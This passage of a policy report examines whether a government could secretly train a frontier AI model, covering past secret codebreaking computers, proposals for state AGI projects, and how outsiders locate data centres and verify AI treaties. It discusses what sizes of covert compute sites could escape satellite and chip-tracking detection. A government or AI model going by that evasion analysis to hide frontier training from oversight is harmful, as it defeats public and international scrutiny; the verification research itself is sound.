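WindsorGreen was to use a chip designed for a single kind of calculation. IBM expected the chip to be at least twice as fast as the one in an earlier machine, WindsorBlue, and hoped it would use half the power. The hardware specialist Andrew Huang told The Intercept that WindsorGreen would far surpass the machines in the TOP500 at codebreaking. Çetin Kaya Koç, who directs a cryptography laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had seen nothing like it and could think of hardly any use besides codebreaking that would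 justify the expense. But Huang thought that even a hundredfold advantage would matter little against modern ciphers with long keys. Another expert, who remained anonymous, thought the machine was probably for guessing passwords and perhaps for breaking older, shorter keys.

The experts inferred from the design that the NSA was the customer, which the documents do not state. Files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden support the inference. In one, GCHQ described an IBM machine called Cyclops, apparently a forerunner of the Windsor computers, as a joint NSA and IBM development. GCHQ was also considering buying a WindsorBlue in 2012. In 2014 the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet reported, based on another Snowden document, that Norway's intelligence service had bought a system based on WindsorBlue. Several allied governments therefore knew about these machines before their citizens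 did.

The NSA declined to comment, and IBM did not respond. A university spokesperson at first could not find any such project and later said that nobody had breached the university's systems. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the story "frustratingly short on details" in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*. Outsiders learned a great deal about the chip, but not whether anyone finished the computer, where it might be, or what encryption it broke.

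The leak is relevant to AI because it came from a partner, and the NSA has less control over a professor's backup drive than over its own buildings. A secret AI project that depended on a chip maker, a cloud company and outside researchers would leave files with all of them.

### Comparing the cases

None of these four cases is known to have involved a trained AI model, so the table uses the computer's results, such as decoded messages or a new way of breaking a cipher, as the third object of secrecy. These results are the nearest equivalent to a model.

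| Case | Machine | Use | Results | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Hidden from the public, 1944 to 1975 | Hidden until the 1970s; full technical history until 2000 | Hidden until the 1970s or later | A historian's questions, then official releases |
| Oak Ridge | Building public by 2005; computer reported in 2012 but unconfirmed | Codebreaking, reported in 2012 but unconfirmed | Still unknown | Unnamed former officials |
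| Utah | Building public before work began; computers never described | Known only in general terms | Still unknown | Contracts, official statements, utility records |
| WindsorGreen | Design hidden until the 2016 find; completion unconfirmed | Codebreaking, as experts inferred from the design | Still unknown | Files on an unprotected university drive |

At Oak Ridge and in Utah, the public knew about the buildings from the start but learned little or nothing about what they produced. This is partly because large construction projects need bidders and federal agencies normally have to review their environmental effects, while no comparable rule makes an agency publish what its programmers are running. The Department of Energy's *CX-034617* (2025), an environmental review notice, made a planned classified data centre public by explaining that existing buildings lacked the power, cooling and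 space for expected growth.

The other two cases fit less well. Britain built a new block at Bletchley Park in 1944 to house more Colossus machines, but this was in wartime on an already secret site, so the public learned nothing from it. With WindsorGreen, outsiders have the chip's design but no building to connect it with. The pattern therefore applies to large construction projects in peacetime, and it rests on only two examples, both from one agency in one country over about a decade.

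Some government surveillance has also been exposed much sooner than Britain's Colossus was. Bamford told Democracy Now! that the NSA read telegrams entering and leaving the United States for about 30 years before a Senate investigation exposed it in the 1970s. But the New York Times revealed the agency's warrantless eavesdropping programme in 2005, four years after it began. Neither secret was about a computer, but both programmes needed people to run them. Binney left the agency because he thought its surveillance was unconstitutional, and Adrienne Kinne, an intercept operator, felt guilty about listening to journalists' private calls. The Colossus staff had no such objections to their work. A secret AI project might not have such loyal staff, since some AI researchers already object publicly to what their employers do.

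These cases cannot show how often governments succeed in hiding a computer, because the table includes only secrets that were exposed or that governments officially released later. The four known cases could come from five attempts, which would mean that hiding a computer almost always fails, or from a hundred, which would mean that it almost always works. The length of time that the known secrets lasted is misleading for the same reason, since the table omits any computer that is still hidden after 40 years. The table could also overstate what governments have hidden. The account of the Oak Ridge computer relies largely on people Bamford did not name, and the machine may have been less impressive than they claimed.

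The past cases also involved smaller amounts of hardware, of different kinds from those used for modern AI. Colossus used valves, WindsorGreen was to use single-purpose chips, and the NSA had its own plant to make chips it could not buy. A government could not make the newest AI chips in a small plant of its own and would have to buy them in bulk from commercial suppliers.

None of these machines is known to have needed hundreds of megawatts. The 200 megawatts at Oak Ridge were only planned. If the 65-megawatt figure for Utah is right, a modern AI data centre with the same power could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of early 2025. Matching the forum guess for a leading model of 2026 would take 390 megawatts, six times as much.

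## Proposals for a government-led AI project and what has been started

Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have discussed having the US government lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. This would be a much larger undertaking than any of the NSA's computers. The proposals differ in how much of the project would be secret.

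### What each proposal would keep secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher fired by OpenAI, made the best-known forecast of a government-led AI project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood its military importance. He thought outright nationalisation was unlikely, and that the companies would more likely work for the government much as defence contractors do. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure, secret laboratory. He also expected Congress to approve enormous sums for chips and power in a public budget.

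In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. This was its top recommendation that year (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project priority for supplies. It did not specify how secret the work should be.

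Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, ask for the most secrecy. Their firm, Gladstone AI, advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They want a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and close cooperation with intelligence operations that would disrupt rival projects abroad. One goal is an AI-powered "denial capability", but they blacked out most of their description of it and randomised the length of the gaps so that nobody could guess the missing words. The public would therefore know the project was possible, but not what the government wanted the model to do.

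Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should run such a project and asks how it could do so more safely. The project's existence would be public from the start, though much of what its models could do would be kept secret. She would cut the data centres off from outside networks so completely that even the president could stop a training run only through a designated person on the inside. She would also have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid a training run. If the Defense Department ran the project, reports by the department's inspector general would be published within 60 days, without the passages that could harm national security.

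*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main alternative outside the United States. It proposes that "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computers but too few of either to keep up alone, pool their chips, staff and data to train frontier models together. Members would regularly share research findings, and the partnership would advertise its transparency to attract researchers who dislike the closed companies. It would still have secrets, because frontier developers protect their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, and the blueprint assumes that the partnership would license its models to members.

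| Proposal | Who would do the work | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 (a forecast) | Companies under government direction | Budget and general purpose | Research, methods and model |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Companies with government contracts | Programme and funding | Not specified |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | A government-backed project at a new site | The general idea | Methods, model and intended uses |
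| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | A single government project | Board, legal basis and edited audits | Model weights and sensitive capabilities |
| Abecassis and colleagues, 2025 | A group of middle-sized countries | Partnership and its aims | Trade secrets and probably weights |

None of these plans depends on a supercomputer whose existence is secret. The Commission left the question of secrecy open. The other plans would keep the model or the methods used to build it secret, but most would make the project's existence public.

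The multinational plan would start with the least compute. Using Epoch AI's data on known clusters, Abecassis and colleagues count about 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. At 35 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 79,000 would provide about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the estimate for Grok 4, and only if every owner gave up its machine. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, all five could together perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the forum guess for a leading model of 2026. But the chips would be split across five sites, most would come from American companies, and leading models would use more compute by then.

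### Where the compute would come from

A government could buy its own chips, hire companies that already have them, or use emergency powers to get ahead of other customers.

El Capitan took six and a half years to acquire, which suggests that buying a supercomputer is the slowest way for a government to get computing power. A government starting from nothing would have to order chips for the frontier AI systems of several years later.

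Contracts are faster because the companies have already built the data centres. Aschenbrenner and the Commission both favoured them, and NNSA already rents a classified cloud from Amazon. Contracts are also better for secrecy, since nobody outside the company would see a new building or an unusual order. However, the company's managers would know, as would the engineers who moved other work off the chips.

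The emergency powers are in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and fill them before their other orders. A government agency marks its order with a priority rating, and the supplier has to deliver a "DO" order before unrated ones and a "DX" order before all others. The Commission wanted the defence secretary to give the AI project's supplies a DX rating. The original Manhattan Project had a similar "AAA" rating, which gave it first claim on materials. The government used the Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, according to Berg and Ho.

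The Act also gives the president some authority to control how scarce materials and services are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use this to take so much of the chip supply that no company could train a frontier model outside the official project, which would come close to nationalisation without a change of ownership. The Act's wording seems to allow this, but she notes that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. So far, the government has made much more limited use of the Act for AI. In 2023 the Biden administration relied on it in an order requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

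Emergency powers are hard to use in secret. The government can order a chip maker to keep quiet about a rated order, but it cannot stop other customers from noticing that their deliveries are late. An order large enough to speed up a frontier project would delay deliveries to the largest companies in the world, and they would want an explanation.

### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a national AI project with plentiful money and political support could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model when they wrote. They did not predict or recommend such a project, and they left open how secret it would be.

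They first asked what the money could buy. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP at its peak, and the Apollo programme 0.8 per cent, which would be about $244 billion a year today. They assumed that the government would spend the larger amount for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware. They also assumed that a dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing power each year, which multiplies the first year's purchase by 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 over the three years:

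$244 billion × 0.8 × 3.99 ≈ $780 billion of hardware at the first year's prices

At that time, a dollar spent on H100 chips bought 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Training at 8 bits doubles the speed. With 40 per cent utilisation and a run of 100 days:

7.8 × 10^11 × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

They then checked this against the supply of chips by projecting Nvidia's US sales and assuming that most of the chips would go to one project. This gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and, by their account, 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With the utilisation and precision from the first calculation, however, 27 million H100s would provide about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which is closer to the headline figure.

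Electricity was the harder problem. Berg and Ho concentrated on a run at a single site, because supplying one place with that much power is the most difficult case. They estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, which is too long. Berg and Ho suggested taking over gas plants already planned for 2027, totalling 8.8 gigawatts, or expanding a large data-centre site such as Abilene and using the Defense Production Act to take electricity from nearby power stations.

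The 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. An H100 server with eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts, including the 10 per cent that Berg and Ho add for cooling and other losses. They expect chips to become 40 per cent more efficient each year, which roughly halves the total to 19 gigawatts. The rest of the reduction seems to come from treating 40 per cent utilisation as if chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed used only 40 per cent of their power. They use much more, because they spend a lot of energy moving data and waiting for it. At the rough figure for present commercial sites of 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the total would be about 25 gigawatts, though newer chips might bring this down to 12.

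Some of the assumptions about money have held up. Abecassis and colleagues reported that American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than the $244 billion that Berg and Ho based on the Apollo program. This investment has happened without a national project, but it is spread across competing companies. Berg and Ho calculated that combining the companies' compute would, by itself, make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring progress forward by about a year.

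The timetable has held up much less well. By late November 2026 the government had announced no such project. A 100-day run ending in December 2027 would have to start by mid-September, less than ten months later. The project would need about 13 times the combined computing power of Colossus 2 and Abilene, and at least seven times the electricity of Colossus 2, even by the low estimate. Berg and Ho warned that the smaller experiments needed before such a large run would cause a further delay, which would be hard to remove by spending more. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2027 now looks unachievable, although the method is still useful for estimating what a later project might do.

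Such a project could not be secret, although Berg and Ho left the question open. It would take nearly 1 per cent of GDP, most of the country's AI chips and several power stations. Every AI company would know about it because the project would have their computers. A government that wanted secrecy would have to settle for a much smaller training run, perhaps one using a tenth of a large company's capacity.

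### Does secrecy protect the lead?

The main argument for secrecy is that stealing a model costs far less than training one. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that training Grok 4 cost about $480 million, excluding salaries, and expect a leading training run to cost $6.6 billion by 2028. A rival that copied the weights would immediately gain the benefit of the whole project and could run the model on computers it already owned.

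Harris and Harris believe that this kind of theft is already happening. Laboratory insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher described a joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because of all the spying. They think China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. In the public cases they cite, a former Google engineer passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, and hackers tried to trick OpenAI employees with fake emails. These cases show that Chinese companies and hackers want American AI secrets, but not that anyone has stolen a frontier model. For the claim that models are being stolen, Harris and Harris rely on people they do not name.

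The risk of theft is serious even without proof that one has occurred. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that concluded that, without government help, companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state. Harris and Harris add that a rival might also sabotage a project.

These are good reasons for guarding the weights and the training methods, but much weaker reasons for hiding the project's existence, because a publicly known project can still protect both. The danger of sabotage is a better reason to hide the location, though a hidden site could still contain compromised equipment, since Harris and Harris report that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for important components.

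Secrecy also shrinks the pool of researchers. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, and treat this as a security problem. A project that excluded them would lose some of the people who know the work best. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of them now live in America and might be happy to stay, so a secret project would not necessarily lose them all, but clearances are slower and harder for foreigners to get.

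Aschenbrenner thought a few hundred people would be enough for the core team, and a government could probably give security clearances to that many. Supporters of secrecy can also argue that a smaller team is better than a larger one whose work leaks to a rival. The case is weaker if the few hundred cleared people don't include the researchers the project most needs. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on refugees from Europe, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was both a valuable scientist and a Soviet spy.

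There would also be less outside scrutiny. Independent researchers now test companies' models and publish the faults they find, but they could not test a model they did not know existed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal checks to replace this scrutiny. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, people with objections could have someone argue their case anonymously, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Board members could come from independent safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

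This would be better than no scrutiny, but she admits that people who understand both AI and auditing are rare and that the science of testing models is immature. Insiders can also share the same blind spots and depend on the project for their careers. Harris and Harris reply that private companies are not very open either. Researchers told them that managers had dismissed security warnings and tried to find out who was talking to the government. A public company with poor security and frightened employees may be little better than a secret project with a strong board.

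If China learned that the United States had a secret AGI project but not how advanced it was, Chinese leaders might assume the worst. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for threats of military action, including nuclear strikes, from a rival who fears the project is close to a decisive advantage. She also proposes telling China if the project stops a dangerous training run and, where possible, providing evidence of the danger.

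Harris and Harris would answer that the race has already started and that China can already see what the companies are doing. If they are right about the spying, effective secrecy would cut off information that China now gets, which would protect the US lead but make China more suspicious. If spies got in anyway, China would be less likely to misjudge the project, but the United States would have all the drawbacks of secrecy and still lose its lead.

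Both sides agree that it is dangerous for a few people to control a powerful AI. Harris and Harris want something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked. They also want a plan for eventually sharing the benefits with the public. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal coup among the emergencies the project should prepare for. Neither solves the problem that voters cannot object to a use of AI they do not know about. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a multinational project would be naturally safer in this respect, because members with different interests would find it harder to agree to keep a model from everyone else. Those differences could also slow the project, and each additional member could leak its secrets.

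### How well the Manhattan Project kept its secrets

Almost every proposal for a state AI project mentions the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The project's record on secrecy is less encouraging than the popularity of the comparison suggests.

The Manhattan Project hid a very large industry from the American public. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Officials listed its cost, about $2 billion, under vague headings in the army's budget. In 1944 they told a few congressional leaders about the project to keep the money coming, but most members voted for the funding without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman led an investigation of war spending as a senator, but stopped asking about the project at the war secretary's request. He received a full account only in April 1945, almost two weeks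 after becoming president.

Soviet intelligence was better informed than most of Congress. Fuchs and a younger physicist, Theodore Hall, passed on information about the plutonium bomb from inside Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that well-known American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. It would be just as easy to notice if leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, although the change would be smaller because many companies already publish so little.

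The Manhattan Project's secrecy partly succeeded, since Germany and Japan apparently learned very little. But the people kept uninformed the longest were mainly Americans, while the Soviet Union, an ally about to become a rival, had good sources. Some of the project's scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan without warning, but the public could not join the debate until it was over. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the official panel of scientists was only advisory, which is one reason she wants her proposed board to have binding powers. She also writes that several scientists later blamed false estimates of German progress for the project's haste.

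AI would also be harder to keep secret than the atomic bomb was. There was no commercial market for atomic bombs before the war, and the government could take over nearly the whole field and control the uranium. AI is already a commercial product, and many companies in several countries know the basic methods. A government could hide one model, but not the fact that such models are possible or roughly how to build them.

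Theft, however, would be worse with AI than it was with the atomic bomb. Stolen model weights are the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still needed reactors, plutonium and four years of work after Fuchs gave it the design. The case for strong security is therefore better than it was in 1943, but total secrecy is less realistic because of AI's commercial origins.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Other analysts prefer to compare AI with electricity or the Industrial Revolution, neither of which a government could have developed at a secret site like Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner and the Commission would probably reply that they mean the scale and urgency of the Manhattan Project, not every detail of how it worked. That is a fair defence, but the name is likely to make readers think of secrecy too.

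### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to an existing government AI project. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs it, and the department's under secretary for science, Darío Gil, is in charge.

The purpose of the Genesis Mission is to use AI for research. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory equipment, AI systems and scientific data. The work covers energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the overall aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

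Trump's order calls for foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular fields of science, and for AI agents that plan and analyse experiments. A model for materials science might predict how an alloy behaves under heat without being able to write a good legal contract. Such a model could be very useful but far from the frontier of general capability. In August 2026 the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, whose name suggests that it does not plan to keep the results secret.

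The order also requires the energy secretary to run the platform in line with the rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners must pass checks before they can use its data, models and computers, and they must follow export controls. Such precautions are to be expected for a system that includes the weapons laboratories, and they allow classified work without making the whole programme secret.

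NNSA's part of Genesis is the least visible. NNSA plans to run its first Genesis projects on its classified cloud, whose listed uses do not include training a large general model. NNSA could add such a project later with little change to the public description of Genesis, which already has "national security" as a theme.

The companies' contributions suggest that the government is more of a customer than a competitor. In late November 2026, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that industry had pledged $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models, tokens (prepaid use of the companies' own models) and other help. In July the department announced just over $800 million in commitments from partners, although the two totals may not count the same things. About 70 organisations had joined the programme's consortium, up from 40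 in the summer.

Money from Congress is scarcer. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee then recommended capping Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. Meanwhile, the department was running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. That left Congress less than two weeks after its November break to agree on a final amount. Gil told FedScoop that his team was "limited by funding" and that he had no higher priority than Congress.

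About 15 federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion, but that money covers many research problems and may include funds they would have spent anyway. Reporters have asked whether the department is taking money from other science to pay for Genesis. Gil denied this in his interview with Zhang.

The Senate committee's figure is less than the $600 million contract for El Capitan and about one five-hundredth of what Berg and Ho assumed for a single year. Even if the department spent all of it on one training run, it could not quite pay for a run like Grok 4's. With this budget, Genesis is not a project to train a frontier model, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Argonne's proposed 100,000-GPU centre could change that, but private investors would have to pay for most of it and the work would be open science.

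Genesis could still give a future president who wanted a classified frontier model a better starting position than Trump had in 2025. The department is cleaning up hundreds of datasets so that AI systems can use them, its laboratories are learning to work with the companies' models, and the contracts and security checks will already be in place. The datasets and partnerships would appear to serve ordinary purposes until someone decided to use them for something else.

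### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a new government body called the "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Although the name sounds much more like a secret AI project than "Genesis Mission" does, "super intelligence" is just Trump's new term for AI. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), he had signed an order five days before the announcement that told agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents.

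The Force is a committee of officials who coordinate policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office among its members. They report to Trump and his chief of staff and are supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, which would be unusual for a secret weapons programme.

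Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what the federal government should do. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents and how the government could use its existing legal powers to respond better, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the group will not be an AI research laboratory.

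Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which already run AI models on classified networks, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". If his report recommends a larger government role in building models, the agencies that would carry it out already report to him. The report is due around the beginning of February 2027, counting from the announcement. Part of it could be classified, so a recommendation for secret work might not appear in the public version.

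Later decisions have not moved towards a government-run project, at least in public. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's work as coordinating prosecutions and lawsuits, protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on new laws. Helping to protect the companies' technology would make less sense if the government were about to take it over.

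Some people who care little about a race with China have also come to support state ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and called for the government to take the companies away from "oligarchs". He wants the government to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from the companies' owners, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to step in for national security. A government that nationalised AI for Ackerman's reasons would struggle to justify keeping its models' activities secret from the public.

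## What outsiders could detect

A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is a conspicuous industrial site with its own substation and cooling plant. Analysts using only public material have become good at finding such sites and estimating their capacity. But they have practised almost entirely on commercial data centres, and most of the owners were not trying to hide them.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

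Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and earlier research. After reading only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

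Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The team dates the construction using free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which are too coarse to show a fan but frequent enough to show roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Local permits can show the number and size of the diesel generators, which need permission because they pollute the air.

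Sharper commercial images let the team count the cooling units and the fans on each. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts their type and size into the amount of heat they can remove. From that heat, the researchers can work back to the power and then to the number of chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

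Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads for servers and network)

IT power is the power used by computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The team counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

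For the second step, suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and uses H100s. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the server and network brings that to about 1,450:

100,000,000 W ÷ 1,450 W ≈ 69,000 chips

The researchers often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a wrong guess can distort the estimate of computing capacity as much as miscounting fans. At 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the rate for recent commercial sites, 100 megawatts would give 110,000.

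Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where the team had another figure to compare with, the errors were smaller, with the model's estimates between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. But the team had adjusted the model using the same comparison figures, so the results probably make it look slightly more accurate than it is.

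The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. This matters here because Amazon runs classified clouds for the US government. Epoch AI expects this data-centre design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, compares images of two commercial sites with announcements by their owners and suppliers. On 21 April 2025, the builder of the site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was apparently still going up in August.

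The other site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two of its substations. A third looked about as large as the one planned for 150 megawatts, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's announcement of another 150 megawatts for xAI supported that estimate. Photographs from an aeroplane also showed 35 gas turbines at the site in April 2025, although the permits on offer covered only 15.

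FAS found satellite images useful for following construction, but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or tracking their work once they are running. The cooling-based estimate for Colossus was 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not a fully independent check.

### How much AI compute is on the map

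Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a public map of 13 large American sites. These sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, or 15 per cent. By 3 December 2026 the map's coverage had risen to an estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

The remaining half includes some compute that is not hidden. The researchers started with the largest American sites, mostly leave out data centres that opened before 2024, and have not yet searched much of the world. Many sites below 100 megawatts also get little publicity. The coverage figure therefore does not show how much compute the researchers could never find.

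Researchers cannot say whether they have mapped a third of the world's AI compute or three quarters, so they could not notice 100,000 missing chips by subtracting what they have mapped from the world total.

The map also shows more about buildings than about who uses them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies sometimes keep their rental agreements secret. A government agency could be one of those undisclosed users.

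### What the verification studies conclude

Researchers who study possible AI treaties have examined secret projects more directly. They ask how one country could check that another was not training a forbidden model, and they usually assume that inspectors would have some legal rights. A journalist or foreign analyst investigating an American weapons laboratory would have no such rights, so the more hopeful conclusions do not apply.

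*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders stop noticing it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At a tenth of that size, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. The paper cites a test by Joshua Clymer in which an image classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This was a single small test, and it does not show how often the classifier would mistake ordinary buildings for data centres.

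Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners were not hiding them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal, and they say this part of their analysis is very uncertain. A training run that matched the forum guess for a leading 2026 model would need about 430,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, well above that range.

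In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over trying to spot secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so production is easier to monitor than the world's buildings. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over several sites, which would make the size of any single building less informative.

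*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification. Three use devices in or near the chips, so they can check only computers that inspectors already know about and can reach. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper rates the effectiveness of these three as unclear. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. The paper treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

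*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on frontier research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find a covert project. His ranking is based on an informal assessment of costs and benefits, not on tests.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that a site of 100,000 H100s on the seabed is technically possible but very impractical, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, and that a government would have easier options on land. Outsiders would most likely notice the ships and shipyards used to build and maintain an underwater site.

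These conclusions rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power estimates for known sites are usually within a factor of 1.4 | Epoch AI | Measurement, partly on data used to adjust the model |
| The map covers 46 per cent of AI compute | Epoch AI | Estimate from chip sales, with a wide range |
| Satellite images reveal sites above 10 megawatts | Koopmanschap and Barten | Measurement, from one small test |
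| Hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible | Koopmanschap and Barten | Judgement, with a rough check against chip sales |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence work best against covert projects | Scher | Informal judgement of costs and benefits |
| A seabed site is less likely than one on land | Teague and colleagues | Engineering calculations, then judgement |

There are few published estimates of how likely outsiders are to find a covert project, or how soon. The closest figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has written a scenario about a deal between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using sales records and the visibility of giant data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, put the share of AI compute in large data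 centres that owners could declare at about 99 per cent.

These percentages are based on the assumption that both governments want to find the chips, so they are of little help in judging a project run by one of them. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so even the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. The scenario's team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain, according to *additional research for plan a*.

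### When the government is the builder

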